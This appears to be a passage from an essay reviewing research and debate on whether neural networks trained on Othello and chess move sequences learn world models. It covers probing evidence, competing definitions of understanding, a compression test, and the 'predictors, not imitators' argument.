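Mitchell's objection concerns the evidence, not what is possible in principle. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls being unimpressed by the first Othello study, because a nonlinear probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. This was already less likely because the same probes did badly on an untrained network. The success of linear probes changed Mitchell's mind, especially after Mitchell and collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result.

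Mitchell still doubts that the network has the right kind of model, and explains why using a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. The lowest step is a table of stored answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which can also show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, can then show where they will be tomorrow, and a simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell compares Othello-GPT's many local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. The predictions are mostly right, but the method is neither general nor easy to use for other questions.

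One of Mitchell's examples is that the network couldn't adapt to a 10×10 board. That is an unfair test of this network, whose vocabulary has no names for the extra squares. The underlying complaint is still valid, because the rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't work even one row down on the ordinary board.

Mitchell thinks people probably use heuristics too, but can't learn nearly as many as machines can. Our limited memory and speed may force us to form general models, in which case machines might need similar limits to do the same.

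### A definition that tolerates heuristics

Li and colleagues asked whether their Othello model had learned "surface statistics" or a representation of the process behind the moves. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* illustrates their case with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves but can't see the board. After many games, it starts calling out legal moves. One of the friends finds seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like the discs in the current game, and rearranges them. The crow comes back and calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which is hard to explain as mere repetition of sounds.

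Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later gave a more exact definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, turns its activations into a simplified description of the world. They add further terms, partly to exclude trivial cases. The last column applies these terms to Chess-GPT.

| Term | Condition | Does Chess-GPT's board qualify? |
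|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read it from the input | Yes, since probes do much worse on an untrained copy |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read it from the output | Yes, since the output is only a score for each of 32 characters |
| Causal | It affects some aspect of the output | Yes, since removing a piece from it changes the moves |
| Causally complete | It determines the output entirely | No, since the estimate of the players' skill also matters |
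| Local | It works only in some situations | Probably, since a similar network is unreliable in strange positions |

Maia-3's board would fail the first condition, because the network receives the board as input.

This definition is deliberately weak. It doesn't require the network to simulate what a move would do, and the network's activations only need to match the world approximately. It also ignores how well the network performs. A program with a complete table of answers for tic-tac-toe would predict every position correctly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would still say that it has no model of the game. They acknowledge that Othello-GPT relies on "brittle heuristics" as well as its internal board, but they still count the board as a world model.

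Yuan and Søgaard also defend emergent world models, citing the similarities they found between different networks' activations, but those similarities lack an untrained baseline.

### Understanding in degrees

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz ask what kind of understanding a mechanism could support. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding means having one internal feature for the many ways a thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such features into facts and, in its more demanding form, updating those facts as the world changes. Principled understanding means replacing stored cases with a compact procedure that covers them all. They place Othello-GPT at the middle level because it updates its internal representation of the board as the game goes on.

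Beckmann and Queloz take seriously an objection about climate models. A simulated climate contains jet streams, and a suitable classifier could find them in the numbers, but nobody would say that the program understands jet streams. They reply that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, that the probe directions for neighbouring squares form a rough grid when plotted, and that editing the network's internal board changes the moves it predicts. The grid is weak evidence, since Li and colleagues found a fainter one using random projections of the moves, and nobody has shown that the network uses the grid.

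The edits are much better evidence that the board matters, but they don't fully answer the objection. Changing the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. A more relevant difference is that training shaped the network's encoding of the board because the encoding helped predict moves, while the jet stream has no such history of selection. Elsewhere in their paper, Beckmann and Queloz describe the view that an internal state can acquire the function of representing something through such a history.

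Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). At first it memorised the sums in its training set. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new ones correctly, because it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation. This procedure works for every pair of numbers. Researchers have found nothing as compact in Othello-GPT, so on present evidence it doesn't reach this level of understanding.

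Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition that doesn't depend on human psychology. A system understands a property of some target to the extent that:

- it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
- the model tracks the property without memorising it;
- suitable "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to those of the target;
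- the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Understanding can come in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could use records of Mars's past positions to estimate its future ones. Kepler could derive the planet's position from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

Freeborn's test for memorisation compares the length of two descriptions of the data. A model captures a pattern only if

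L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) is the length of the model, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the model leaves unspecified. A rough calculation shows how this applies to Othello-GPT. Its 20 million random games contain about 1.2 billion moves. Naming one of 60 squares takes log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits, so a plain list takes about 7.1 billion bits. If ten moves are legal on average, a network that identifies them reduces this to 3.3 bits per move, or 4.0 billion bits. Storing its roughly 25 million weights at 32 bits each adds 0.8 billion. The total of 4.8 billion is well below 7.1 billion, so the network has captured a pattern.

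Listing the 112,000 championship games would take only about 40 million bits, a twentieth of the space needed to store the network's weights at 32 bits each. The championship network therefore had plenty of room to memorise its games, but this doesn't show that it did, because networks can usually work with far fewer bits per weight.

Because the definition refers to a particular property, it also raises the question of what an imitator is supposed to understand. Maia-3 learned to predict the moves people play. It could understand better than any grandmaster how players rated 1000 choose their moves, and still understand chess less well than a grandmaster does.

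Freeborn expects understanding in deep learning systems to be "fractured", meaning that competence is spread over many locally reliable pieces and internal variables don't match the natural ones. Othello-GPT fits only the first half of this description. It computes the board in pieces, but the resulting variables match the squares and their owners very closely.

### Predicting people and being one of them

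Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained to predict people can need more ability than they have. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is much harder. Predicting a mistake is also harder than making one, because people make mistakes without trying, while the predictor has to work out which mistake a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play someone's errors without being as error-prone herself.

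Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs, OpenAI's language models, are trained on a task harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit agree that the task can demand more than human ability, but object to what Yudkowsky infers from its difficulty. Christiano imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player receives the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult. Kulveit argues that knowing what a loss function rewards in principle doesn't help much in predicting what a system with limited resources will learn. Predicting someone's random errors may never be worth the effort, and the simplest way to predict systematic errors may be to reproduce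 the process that causes them.

A later review on the page of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* reduces the argument to the claim that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That claim is sound, but it doesn't establish how far any actual model will improve.

Chess results partly support both sides. Maia-2 encodes threats even when it predicts that a weak player will overlook them, much as the actress comparison suggests. But accuracy in predicting weak players' moves levels off at around 50%, and adding search hardly improves it, which fits Kulveit's point about random errors.

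Another commenter, titotal, expected that a future GPT trained on every human chess game but no computer games would become brilliant at modelling the world's best players and still lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that if each game record named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could produce superhuman play when prompted with a White win. The nearest existing test is Allie, whose rating input also comes before the moves. Without search, Allie fell well short of the requested strength against strong opponents, though a much better predictor might come closer.

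The training objective can't prove the sceptics right either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses levels of description, because people, described at the same level, are predictors of their next sensory input.

### Four points of disagreement

Much of the dispute depends on whether a world model has to be unified. Mitchell wants something general and compact, whereas Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a board state that can be read from the network, however the network computes it. The local rules in Othello-GPT's neurons are evidence against a unified model. The network trained on two versions of Othello used one shared board representation for both, which is modest evidence for one.

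To count as understanding, an internal model may also have to work outside familiar play. Mitchell considers adapting to new situations part of having such a model, and Vafa and colleagues judge a network by whether it treats positions consistently. By these standards, the chess networks' illegal moves in strange positions count against them. The Othello network trained on random games did nearly perfectly when researchers replaced some of its moves, so next-move prediction doesn't always produce such fragile models.

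There is wider agreement that a network's internal model should guide its actions. Edits to Chess-GPT's internal board show that its model does, but Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess network sometimes made moves that were impossible on the board it had encoded.

Game experiments are least useful for testing reference to something beyond the game. A chess knight is whatever moves as a knight does, and people can play without physical pieces. If the islanders had played chess by telegraph, the octopus might have learned to play legally without seeing a board. Bender and Koller allow that people can talk about abstract worlds, and a chess position might be one. If so, the encoded board is at least a candidate for what the moves refer to. If reference instead requires contact with physical things or with other people's intentions, no probe or edit could show that a network trained on move lists has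 it.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Mitchell could agree with Li, Viégas and Wattenberg on every measurement of Othello-GPT and still disagree with them about whether it has a world model. Both sides know this. Li and the others call the question of whether a network "understands" its input "a recipe for (ironically) misunderstandings" and offer their definition as a replacement. Mitchell suggests asking which questions a model can answer, how much work it takes to get the answers, and how well the model adapts to new situations. Experiments can address all of these even if people disagree about what "understand" means.

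Freeborn notes that researchers often argue about more measurable substitutes for understanding, such as whether a network interpolates between its training examples or extrapolates beyond them. But the answer can again depend on the definition, even when the network's behaviour is the same. If interpolating means staying within the smallest convex region that contains all the training examples, then nearly every new input in a space with a hundred or more dimensions requires extrapolation. If it means staying close to the patterns that natural data follow, most successful predictions are interpolation.

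Other disagreements are about facts, such as how often chess networks rely on their encoded boards. More than half of the neurons in Othello-GPT's sixth layer also have no adequate explanation in terms of local rules. If those neurons turned out to implement a general procedure, Mitchell's comparison with Ptolemy would be much weaker.

Bender and Koller's position depends partly on their definition of understanding as recovering what a speaker intends. But they also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they asked GPT-2 for help with the bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because developers now train them on images, human feedback and the results of running code, so they no longer learn from form alone. The game networks are closer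 to the systems Bender and Koller had in mind.

### From board games to language models

Several researchers are cautious about generalizing from these results. Beckmann and Queloz call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment, since the game has 64 squares, three possible states for each and no hidden information. A network that can track such a board might not be able to track an open-ended, noisy world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, and speculate that general-purpose systems have at most local ones. Mitchell finds some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello and chess, but no strong evidence of abstract ones in language models.

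Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that a network trained to predict text learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. Quanta Magazine, by contrast, reported in 2025 that today's generative AIs appear to learn "bags of heuristics". Results from Othello-GPT can't establish either claim about systems thousands of times larger that learn from very different data.

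The game results show that next-token training can produce an encoding of a hidden state that the network then uses. Whether this has happened in a given language model, for a given subject, is a separate question.

Chess-GPT is a closer comparison for language models than the random-game Othello network, because it learned from what people do. If language models share the chess networks' weakness in unfamiliar positions, they may represent common situations better than rare ones, but this is only a hypothesis to test.

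Freeborn sets language models aside because they raise two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a model understands human language, and whether that gives it an understanding of the world. A language model could understand perfectly how engineers write about bridges and still be unable to tell which bridges would stand. In chess the two questions are nearly the same, because a network that can work out what each move in a transcript does has also worked out the position.

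Researchers can look for understanding in language models directly. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers raised the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. As with the board edits, they could read the feature and edit it to change the output. But they had nothing like the true board to check the feature against, because nobody can list everything a language model would have to represent about a bridge.
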